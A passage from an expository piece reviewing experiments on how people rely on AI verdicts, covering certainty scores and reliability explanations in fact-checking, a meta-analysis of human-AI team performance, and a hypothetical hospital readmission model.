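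The design also limited what the explanations could achieve. To separate the effects of certainty and correctness, Warren and colleagues chose claims so that verdicts with high certainty were right no more often than verdicts with low certainty. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others, even though certainty did not predict correctness in this experiment. Explaining why certainty was high or low could not change that, so an explanation could help only by drawing attention to something in the evidence.

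The certainty figure was hard to interpret in any case. It came from the entropy of the model's output and was not the chance that the verdict was right. For example, the model labelled one claim "False" with a certainty of 31%. A reader who took this to mean a 31% chance of being right would conclude that "True" was the better answer.

A reliability explanation can reveal that a model has misread its evidence, as one did for the same claim, that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. One of the documents had a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation reasonably listed the headline as contradicting the claim, but it also listed a fragment of the headline, with the denial cut off, as agreeing with the claim and lowering the certainty. Anyone who opened the document could see that part of the model's doubt came from a misreading. One participant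 reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations, though another in the group with uncertainty explanations found some of them contradictory and confusing.

People used the evidence most. They named it as a basis for 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation and 31% for the certainty. In the group without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Those who read less made about as many appropriate choices, so the explanations may have saved them work. This fits the view that people benefit from whatever lets them verify an answer.

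In trial sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. The evidence was so useful that people often read the documents and paid little attention to anything else, including the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether people would use the AI's verdict, and limited them to five minutes per claim. In forecasting, a reliability explanation competes less with the documents, because nothing in a patient's file states whether she will return, but the experiment can't show how much the explanation would help there.

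### Relative skill across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate.

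The readmission model belongs to the less favourable group, because it is right 85% of the time and the doctor 75%. The general pattern suggests that real doctors would end up between these two figures. To reach 87%, they would have to follow the model almost every time for the common type, including in many cases where they disagree with it. Seeing the 90% figure on the screen might matter as much for this as seeing the 65%.

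Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the combination did not do significantly better or worse in experiments that showed people explanations, or in those that showed the AI's confidence. This counts against the claim that such displays help in general. But the experiments compared also differ in their tasks, participants and models, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment. The result also averages over very different situations. If people are worse than the AI at every level of confidence, as in the income experiment, a score can't improve on the AI's accuracy. An average that includes such cases will understate how much a score helps where people have knowledge of their own.

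The experiments also differ in when people saw the AI's advice. Zhang and colleagues and Papantonis and Belle made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the verdict from the start. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues on students at risk of dropping out, explanations raised reported trust only among people who had first given their own answer. They also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists received the AI's advice with a confidence score and agreed with it less often if they had already recorded their own diagnosis. A doctor on a ward who sees the prediction as soon as she opens the file may respond to a score differently from the participants in either income experiment.
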